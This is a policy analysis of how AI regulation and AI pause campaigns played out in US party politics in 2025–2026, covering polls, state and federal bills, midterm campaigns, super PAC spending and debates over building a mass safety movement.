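Voters do not clearly favour either party on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from late February and early March 2026, 33 per cent thought that both parties were inadequate on AI and another 24 per cent saw little difference between them, according to The Washington Times (2026). In April, Democrats led on the issue by 51 per cent to 46 in a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, does not consider this lead a clear advantage, given the margin of error.

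The September polls differ on which party has the advantage on AI. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led by 42 per cent to 40, a virtual tie. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats in a survey of 1,074 likely voters. Democrats led on AI by 42 per cent to 29 in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026).

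The questions gave people different ways to avoid choosing a party. Almost everyone in the Fox poll named one, compared with 71 per cent in Quinnipiac's. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 people trusted neither party and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally, which left only about 40 per cent who preferred one. Even among each party's supporters, only about half thought their side was better equipped to deal with AI. When a question pushes undecided people to choose, many probably name the party they usually vote for.

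A party can also lead on an issue because it is popular overall, not because it owns the issue. Quinnipiac found Democrats 13 points ahead on AI, almost the same as their 12-point lead in voting intentions for the House of Representatives. In the Times/Siena poll, however, AI was the only issue on which Republicans led, even though Democrats were ahead on the economy and immigration. If a party owned AI as Republicans have long owned taxes, it would lead consistently across polls.

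### How much AI matters to voters

Fear of AI can have little effect on voters' political priorities. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27 per cent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. Most of those who prioritised AI therefore did not think extinction likely, and may have been thinking about jobs, electricity prices or their children.

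Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. Some may also have called extinction likely without much thought. Either way, a politician who ignored their fears in June 2026 would have risked few votes.

AI has become more important to voters since then. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October, the largest increase for any issue that year. In October, AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61 per cent), jobs and the economy (44 per cent) and health care (41 per cent). People are more likely to include an issue when they can choose five rather than two, so the October figure is not directly comparable with The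 Argument's 6 per cent.

The sharpest part of the rise came while AI researchers' warnings and reports of rogue AI agents were in the news, and it could fade when the coverage does. Quinnipiac found in September that 71 per cent of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but those voters could still choose an opponent because of inflation, just as many supporters of the Freeze voted for Reagan in 1984.

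## How American politicians divided over AI

Voters of both parties still mostly wanted AI regulated in late 2026, but their representatives had been moving apart for several years. The two parties' politicians were much closer when Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff began surveying state legislators in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026). They emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. Sixty-five per cent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

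The parties disagreed more about what to do. Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. They also disagreed about some uses of AI. Fifty-one per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits. For self-driving cars, the figures were close, at 28 and 31 per cent.

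Only about 2 per cent of legislators took part in the survey, and they may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a gap between the parties of less than about 17 points could easily be due to chance. The survey is therefore better evidence that the parties disagreed over formal regulation than that they closely agreed on the risks.

### What turned an AI bill into a party fight

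Jacobson and colleagues also studied four state laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They identify four possible triggers of party conflict: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for and against the bill, and which existing policy area it falls into.

In 2019, supporters of an Idaho bill saved it by shifting its focus from bias to transparency. The bill concerned software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, at first wanted to require proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias existed, and the bill only narrowly left its committee. Chaney then dropped the requirement and argued that people should be able to see how the software worked. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bill also had help from bail insurance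 companies, which stood to lose business to the software.

The policy tool mattered more in Illinois. A 2019 law, passed with support from both parties, required employers to tell job applicants if AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, legislators proposed an amendment requiring companies that relied only on AI to choose whom to interview to report applicants' race and ethnicity. The amendment had no means of enforcement, but a small group of Republicans voted against it, and some legislators thought it would burden small businesses.

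Jacobson and colleagues suspect that politicians who agree on weak rules may still disagree about stronger ones. Republicans may accept a duty to notify people in order to prevent stronger regulation, while Democrats may accept it as a step towards such regulation.

Two Colorado bills show how the triggers can work together.

| | Insurance pricing, 2021 | Facial recognition, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Discrimination, especially by race | Several social and ethical risks, including racial discrimination |
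| Policy tool | Insurers test their own systems and report the results | Police and public schools pause new purchases while a working group develops policy |
| Witnesses | Twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups in favour; insurers and chambers of commerce opposed or seeking major changes; no academics | Six academics in favour; two industry witnesses opposed |
| Policy area | Insurance and consumer protection | Policing combined with education |
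| Vote | Along party lines | Republicans divided |

The facial-recognition bill was stricter than the previous year's insurance bill, but it won over some of the legislators who had opposed that bill most vocally. Insurers were an established industry with experienced lobbyists, while the facial-recognition companies had less lobbying experience and could not rely on their customers for support. A representative of Colorado's police chiefs encouraged a pause on new purchases until there were rules and trustworthy guidance.

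The bills differed in all four respects, so they cannot show which trigger mattered most. They also differed in whom they regulated. Republicans who oppose rules for private companies may be more willing to restrict what the government buys, so the Colorado pause is weak evidence that they would support a pause on AI development. Because Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, they would have missed any that failed because of party conflict.

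### Congress and the fight over state laws

Congress also began with proposals that committed its members to little. In 2024 House leaders of both parties appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to a task force on AI. Its report made 85 recommendations, and Don Beyer, a Democratic member, told NOTUS that all 24 members had co-sponsored them. Members could support the recommendations without settling how strictly the government should regulate AI companies.

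Politicians had to take a position on AI when the House passed a budget bill in May 2025 that would have stopped states from regulating it for ten years. After protests from both parties, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from the bill (Curi 2026, *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*). Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, was the only senator who voted to keep it, so the gap between the parties was about 2 percentage points.

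The vote made Republicans look more opposed to preemption than they were. Even Ted Cruz, the ban's chief sponsor, voted to remove it once it had clearly failed. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to block state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center was still arguing a year later that no president or agency could erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

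The most serious attempt at a compromise came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the federal government would require the leading AI companies to be audited twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Like the Freeze resolutions of 1982, the draft had a sponsor from each party, but this did not win over the other members of either party.

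By the autumn, Congress had agreed on little else. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that lawmakers were far from agreeing on how to address AI's risks. As of late September, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on AI's electricity costs, according to *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026).

### Two ways of counting Congress

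NOTUS tried to measure the division in June 2026 by collecting public statements and bills on AI from members of Congress. It found enough material to classify 256 members, slightly under half of the total, as generally positive, generally critical or mixed. Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15 per cent held the opposite view. The party gap in positive views was therefore about 55 points, far wider than the gaps among voters on most questions about regulation.

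NOTUS acknowledges that its classifications were subjective. It left out members who had said nothing about AI, and who may have had weaker or less partisan views. It also emailed every member to check its judgement, and 12 of the 134 Democrats it classified (about 9 per cent) ended up in the mixed group instead of the critical one. Without those changes, Democrats would have looked almost as united against AI as Republicans were for it. Dave Min, a California Democrat, had warned that AI could lead to "a revolution", but then sent NOTUS a statement that also praised the innovation AI was producing.

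Newsweek reached a different result that September. It scored every sitting member on five subjects, from 1 for an AI sceptic to 5 for an AI booster. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the party averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. On national security, Republicans averaged 4.4 and Democrats 3.9, according to *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026).

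Part of the difference probably comes from what NOTUS counted as a positive view of AI. One of its examples is Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican who had argued for easier permits so that companies could build more AI infrastructure. Someone can hold that view and still want safety tests for advanced models. NOTUS put each member in a single category, so it may have combined a sharp division over construction with a smaller one over safety. Newsweek's averages can hide divisions within a party, because a party split evenly between scores of 1 and 5 has the same average as one whose members all score 3.

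### Politicians who broke with their party

Few Republicans in Congress worry about AI. NOTUS classed at most 17 of 118 as critical. The best known is Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make companies submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme before releasing them. Outside Congress, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed state rules on AI and data centres in December 2025, and argued that a president could not override state laws by executive order. Hawley attacks large technology companies and DeSantis defends the powers of the states, so Republican voters can hear a conservative case for regulating AI.

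Some Democrats are friendly to the AI industry. According to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), Ritchie Torres of New York was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from groups that favour faster AI development. Others avoid sounding hostile to technology, or they share Republicans' fear of falling behind China. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the industry's campaign money also affects members of Congress.

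### Trump's conflicting signals

Trump gave Republican voters no consistent party cue on AI in the autumn of 2026. In August he had posted that communities without data centres would end up "backwards and poor". On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). About two weeks later, AI leaders signed a White House accord on what Trump now called "super intelligence". He described their voluntary commitments as "morally binding", according to *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as White House Signs "Morally Binding" Superintelligence Accord* (2026). He also ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

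In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His tone had changed more than his policy, since he still opposed strict rules for companies.

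Trump also discussed AI with China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen that month. He said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders accepted that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

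Even vague talks with China make it harder for Republicans to argue that any limit on AI would help China, because a joint limit would bind both countries. Trump has long opposed AI regulation, which gives him the same advantage in limiting AI that hawks have in making peace. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, thinks Trump might change his position if enough of the public wanted him to, since he has never been very committed to particular policies. But Trump would then choose the terms, as Reagan did with the missile treaty.

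### Technology in the midterm campaign

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), after many of them had campaigned against the technology industry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements on the subject in 136 races for Congress or governor, from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements mentioning "Big Tech".

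Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wanted Democrats to win, so it had reason to make the trend look impressive. Its researchers also searched for phrases such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", so they would count an advertisement about electricity bills but might miss one about losing control of AI. The results show that Democrats attacked technology companies much more often than Republicans did, but not that Democrats campaigned on the dangers of advanced AI.

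Preemption also became a campaign issue. The Democratic group Tomorrow Together spent $4 million on advertisements against four House Republicans who had voted for the 2025 budget bill when it still contained the ban on state AI rules. In polls the group commissioned, voters in those districts were more concerned about blocking state rules than about data centres. At least two of the four, Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin and Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, lost their seats.

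Some Republicans tried to distance themselves from data centres. Jon Husted had welcomed them as Ohio's lieutenant governor, but as a senator he sponsored a bill to stop companies passing on to households the cost of upgrading the electricity grid. The bill failed, and Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who blamed him for giving tax breaks to data-centre companies. In South Carolina, Senator Darline Graham kept defending data centres. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7, in a state where Republicans usually win easily.

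It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to these defeats. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the following day were AI boosters. But the NOTUS count suggests that 70 per cent of all House Republicans were boosters. If so, a random group of 15 would include at least 13 boosters about one time in eight. The two organisations defined their categories differently, so this is only a rough check. Voters were also unhappy about prices, corruption and Trump, which would have hurt Republicans whatever their views on AI.

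### What the super PACs bought

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily to influence AI policy. One, Leading the Future, favors light regulation and a single national standard. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, favors stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and the company gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not be used for elections. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats, so both were trying to keep allies in each party.

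The wider group of organisations that favour faster AI development leaned towards Republicans. Rouhandeh found that they had spent $18.5 million on Republicans, about 63 per cent of the two-party total, and $11 million on Democrats. Groups sceptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

The table covers some of the competitive races in which the two networks backed candidates. The figures come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), and include some primary spending.

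| Race | Candidate | Network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | Leading the Future and an allied group | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st House district | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st House district | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Lost |
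| Florida, 25th House district | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th House district | Scott Singer (Republican) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd House district | Rhett Marques (Republican) | Public First | $960,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Public First | $274,000 | Won |

Five of the six Republicans lost, including two of the three backed by the network that wants stronger safeguards. In Florida, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. Party therefore explains these results better than AI policy does. Public First had more success in Colorado's 8th district, where it spent $600,000 opposing the Republican Gabe Evans. Evans lost to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had sponsored an early state law on AI.

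The networks' largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, so the November results are a poor test of how much their spending can influence elections.

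*Three midterm tests of AI's political influence* (Curi, 2026) found that their advertisements rarely mentioned AI. The advertisements therefore gave voters few clues about where each party stood on it. But in the Kansas Senate race, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two of the best-known politicians on the left, would try to regulate it for their own benefit. Republican voters who knew nothing about AI policy could tell from this which side was theirs. The Republican candidate lost anyway, but if advertisements like this became common, they could make regulation look like a left-wing cause.

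### Data centres and dangerous AI

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures carried no party labels, so Republicans could vote against a data centre and for Republican candidates, as they could in the Freeze referendums. But people are most likely to organise such votes where a project is already unpopular, so the results probably overstate opposition elsewhere.

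The polls suggested that some opponents of data centres would accept them on better terms. People who fear losing control of AI would still worry if every data centre had clean energy and cheap water. Stopping enough data centres could slow AI development by limiting computing power, but people can oppose a local data centre without wanting to slow AI.

Data centres and the danger of advanced AI also divide politicians differently. Newsweek found the parties in Congress furthest apart on data centres, which Democrats have made a regular line of attack. Far fewer candidates campaigned on the danger of advanced AI. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate race, wants to ban superintelligence, but during the campaign he tied AI to jobs and the cost of living. His victory is therefore weak evidence of how voters feel about a ban.

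Amram counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who had made public statements taking catastrophic risks from AI seriously. An AI model did the first round of grading, and Amram checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members. Even if the Senate figure is about right, those senators would still have to agree on a law, and Trump could veto it.

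## How AI pause campaigns try to keep support in both parties

A law to pause AI would need either President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Campaigners have sought support in both parties since at least 2025, mainly by getting well-known people from the left and the right to sign the same statements.

### Statements that both sides could sign

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, among the signatories. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*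 (2026) also lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who was the country's top military officer under both George W. Bush and Obama. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

A Republican who hears about superintelligence from Bannon and a Democrat who hears about it from Rice can each conclude that their own side opposes it. But these political figures had all left government, so none of them could vote for a prohibition.

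The wording was also open to interpretation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Someone who expects researchers to solve the safety problem in two years could sign alongside someone who thinks they never will. The institute also overstated its public support. Its poll found that 5 per cent of Americans favoured leaving AI development unregulated, and its president, Max Tegmark, used this to claim that 95 per cent did not want a race to superintelligence.

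In January 2026 the institute invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans to agree on a longer document. According to Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, church leaders, union representatives, pro-Trump commentators and progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president did not know who else was coming until they walked in. The institute excluded the AI industry because it had seen companies' views dominate similar events. Even the least popular principle won approval from 94 per cent of attendees, though they were not a random sample.

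The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles on subjects such as chatbots that exploit children, AI monopolies and criminal penalties for executives. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and several religious groups. Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union, told Nguyen that her union could put only so much pressure on lawmakers by itself, but could do more alongside other unions, religious organisations and allies from the other side of politics.

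### PauseAI and ControlAI

PauseAI wants an international treaty to stop companies training the most powerful general AI systems until they can do so safely. Felix De Simone, organising director of its American branch, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that people could join for many reasons, provided they accepted the group's proposed solutions. He began his career in environmental policy and regards climate change as a warning because it has become a party issue in the United States. He said "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs".

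ControlAI, a London-based group, mostly approaches politicians directly. Alfour, who originated this plan, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. Alfour complains that other organisations act as if policymakers already knew about these things and needed persuading, and so worry too much about looking respectable.

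By December 2025, more than 100 British MPs and peers had backed ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. They included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister. CND had concentrated on Labour because the party's conference voted on policy. ControlAI can recruit politicians one at a time from any party. This avoids a public fight like the one at Scarborough, but the politicians it recruits cannot commit their parties to anything. Binding regulation is also a milder demand than a pause.

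### What is known about the activists' politics

No published survey seems to show how AI pause activists vote, so there is nothing comparable to Parkin's study of CND. Some organisers come from the left. Jeremy Ornstein, who helped set up the campaign group Humans First, had been prominent in the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposed Trump. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, is by someone who says they have campaigned all their life for economic equality and lower emissions. Members may not share these organisers' politics, but the organisers are the people journalists and opponents notice.

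The protests have been small. A San Francisco march in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Many people in AI safety have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Its politics are hard to place. A former Biden official quoted in the same article said that the left in Washington thinks effective altruists are "the devil", while Silicon Valley regards them as nearly as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren.

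### Humans First and the limits of a shared alarm

Humans First began by trying to put left and right in one organisation. In March 2026 dozens of New Yorkers met in a church hall to hear speakers including Ornstein and Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show. A month later the group relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives". Its new leader was Amy Kremer, who had been active in the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and had helped organise Trump's rally in Washington on 6 January 2021. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer called the original plan "a great idea" in theory, but said that the left and the right work in completely different ways and even use different words.

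Conservatives who distrust AI have their own reasons. Kremer worried about chatbots manipulating children and resented the technology companies that had banned Trump from social media. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her first objection to the 2025 plan to block state AI laws was that it would undo a child-protection law Texas had just passed. None of these concerns leads directly to a pause, since a company could, for example, make its chatbots safe for children and keep building more capable systems.

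The same is true of many worries on the left. A union may want protection for its members' jobs, and a town may want cheaper electricity. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that climate campaigners disagree about a great deal but all want to slow and reverse global heating. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and people who fear human extinction don't share a goal in that way.

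Only one of the declaration's 33 principles calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, and its wording is almost the same as the 2025 statement's. The declaration does not propose a treaty or a pause on other advanced systems. It requires independent oversight but does not specify whether the federal government, the states or some other body should provide it. Republicans and Democrats would be most likely to disagree on these questions. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, noted when signing that the sections on liability and competition still needed work.

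### Sanders's bills

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, did more than any other politician to turn the demand for a pause into legislation. On 25 March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of data centres, which his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, calls "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The halt would last until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains with workers and protect communities and the environment. According to w.media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026), the bill would also restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June.

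In August, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause development and warning that senators would act if they did not. He quoted the companies' promises, including Meta's 2025 statement that it would stop developing a model that reached a critical level of risk the company could not reduce.

The following month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed permanently banning superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the ban would extend to any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

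The proposals differ in what they would stop and for how long.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Until when | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not stated |
| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Building or expanding data centres | Congress passes laws on AI's safety, economic and environmental effects | Congress |
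| Humans First letter, May 2026 | Releasing the most powerful new models | The president has examined and approved them | President Trump |
| Superintelligence bill, September 2026 | Developing superintelligence, and for a time other advanced AI | Permanently for superintelligence; for other advanced AI, until a new agency has set rules | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

Bannon signed both the October statement and the Humans First letter, but neither committed him to a permanent ban or a new federal department. To support the data centre bill, a conservative who fears extinction would also have to accept its conditions about workers and the environment.

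Sanders's language probably makes the proposals harder for Republicans to support. He presents the danger as the work of "Big Tech oligarchs", which fits his long-standing campaign against billionaires. Some people on the right are sympathetic, however. After the March bill, Senator Josh Hawley said he shared some of the sponsors' concerns, and Bannon also opposes data centres.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a conservative response to the August letter, mainly argues that agreements between countries don't stop dangerous technology. Five countries had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. The article credits American promises to defend allies more than the treaty for limiting the spread of these weapons, and ends by warning that "unilateral disarmament does not work". Four new nuclear powers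 in more than 50 years could equally be a sign that the treaty helped. The warning is more persuasive against the data centre bill, because the bill's export restrictions would make AI development in China harder but would not stop it.

### Names that opponents use

British ministers in 1983 called CND's policy "one-sided disarmament", and calling an AI pause "unilateral disarmament" makes the same criticism. Either party can use the label. According to Leicht's *Press Play To Continue*, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the data centre bill within hours, using the words "idiocy" and "China First". When New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, halted new data centres for a year, a White House official told Axios (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026) that Democrats wanted to weaken America's lead over China. That statement gave Republicans a much clearer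 party cue than Warner's and Fetterman's criticism.

Campaigners are also called "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and "Luddites", people who oppose technology in general. Neither label is tied to a party. But the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026) calls Sanders "the socialist senator", so readers learn who is behind the proposal before they can judge it.

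The accusation most like those of the Cold War is that the movement is "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign paid for by rich donors. Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claims that effective altruists hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover" while their staff, donors and policies remained overwhelmingly Democratic. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that her group had taken no money from Moskovitz and had become independent before she joined.

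Humans First gained little trust on the right by dropping its left-wing partners. By August conservative outlets were disavowing the group, and a source told Axios that nobody in it had any influence in the White House. Liberals with anti-Trump signs had turned up at its data centre protests. Its spokesman, Chris Barron, replied that Trump's movement had also grown by converting people. SANE had a similar experience in 1960, when removing suspected Communists did not satisfy its accusers.

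PauseAI faces another kind of guilt by association. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man arrested afterwards had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack and forbids its members to break the law.

### Outside the parties, or inside one

Campaigners who want to stay outside the parties mean different things by it. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that a movement seeking treaties and limits on computing power cannot avoid politics, but should avoid "hobby politics", such as its members' opinions on immigration or the Middle East, because these make it less credible to people who might otherwise agree about AI. The left-wing activist who wrote *The current AI strategic landscape* also fears a split between left and right, but has "zero interest" in pretending to be conservative.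 Even if a movement discourages its members from raising other causes, it cannot easily hide their political backgrounds.

Some politicians would rather claim the issue for their own party. Casar, who leads the progressives in the House, considers public anger over companies using AI to set prices an opening for Democrats. He told Politico that he smelled "blood in the water", according to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*. On the right, Daniel Horowitz warned in The Blaze's *Big Tech’s AI boom hits voters hard* that Democrats were already winning elections by attacking data centres, and that the first party to recognise voters' worries would get the credit.

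A party identified with the issue would have a reason to spend time on it in Congress, as Democrats did for the Freeze. But a bill to pause AI would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets a minority block most bills. Even if all 42 senators whom Amram counted as taking catastrophic risks seriously supported a pause, the bill would still be 18 votes short. Casar and Horowitz were both talking about prices, land and electricity, so the winning party could keep its promises to voters without slowing AI development.

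### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that people worried about AI safety should not build a popular movement at all. In Leicht's view, useful policies change as the technology does, whereas movements need a fixed demand and tend to treat any change as betrayal. A movement built around stopping at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would already be campaigning for something unworkable. Nobody can see whether a policy reduces the risk of extinction in the way that road-safety campaigners can count deaths. Leicht expects such a movement to drift towards more popular complaints about jobs, the environment or big companies.

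Leicht also thinks organising can damage existing support. In his view, senators rejected the ban on state AI laws because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If safety groups had visibly organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as bought. He prefers narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

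Leicht applied this argument to the pause coalition a week after the data centre bill appeared. He calls the coalition a horseshoe because it joins the two ends of the political spectrum without the middle. Sanders and Hawley have agreed before, for example on capping credit-card interest, with little result. Moderates can benefit from condemning a pause, since doing so shows voters and donors that their own rules are not anti-technology. Radical protesters sometimes help moderates who share their aims by making them look reasonable, but Leicht sees no moderates in Congress who want a gentler pause.

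Leicht's most serious objection is that if the coalition succeeded, it might pause AI only in the United States, which, for people who fear extinction, could be worse than no pause. Defeating the ban on state laws was relatively easy because its opponents only had to say no. To write a law, they would have to agree on details. The groups worried about jobs or electricity are larger than those worried about extinction, and a moratorium in the United States alone could give them what they want. A treaty would take much longer, and politicians would want a victory before the presidential primaries. But if only the United States paused, chips, money and researchers would move abroad, possibly to undemocratic countries.

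### The replies to Leicht

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* disputes several of these steps. It argues that American security officials would strongly oppose a purely national pause, so the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. It also says that politics is changing quickly as people pay more attention to AI, and that passing a moderate law is not a success if the danger remains. Because an anti-AI movement is forming anyway, the paper argues that people worried about extinction should join it and try to influence its demands.

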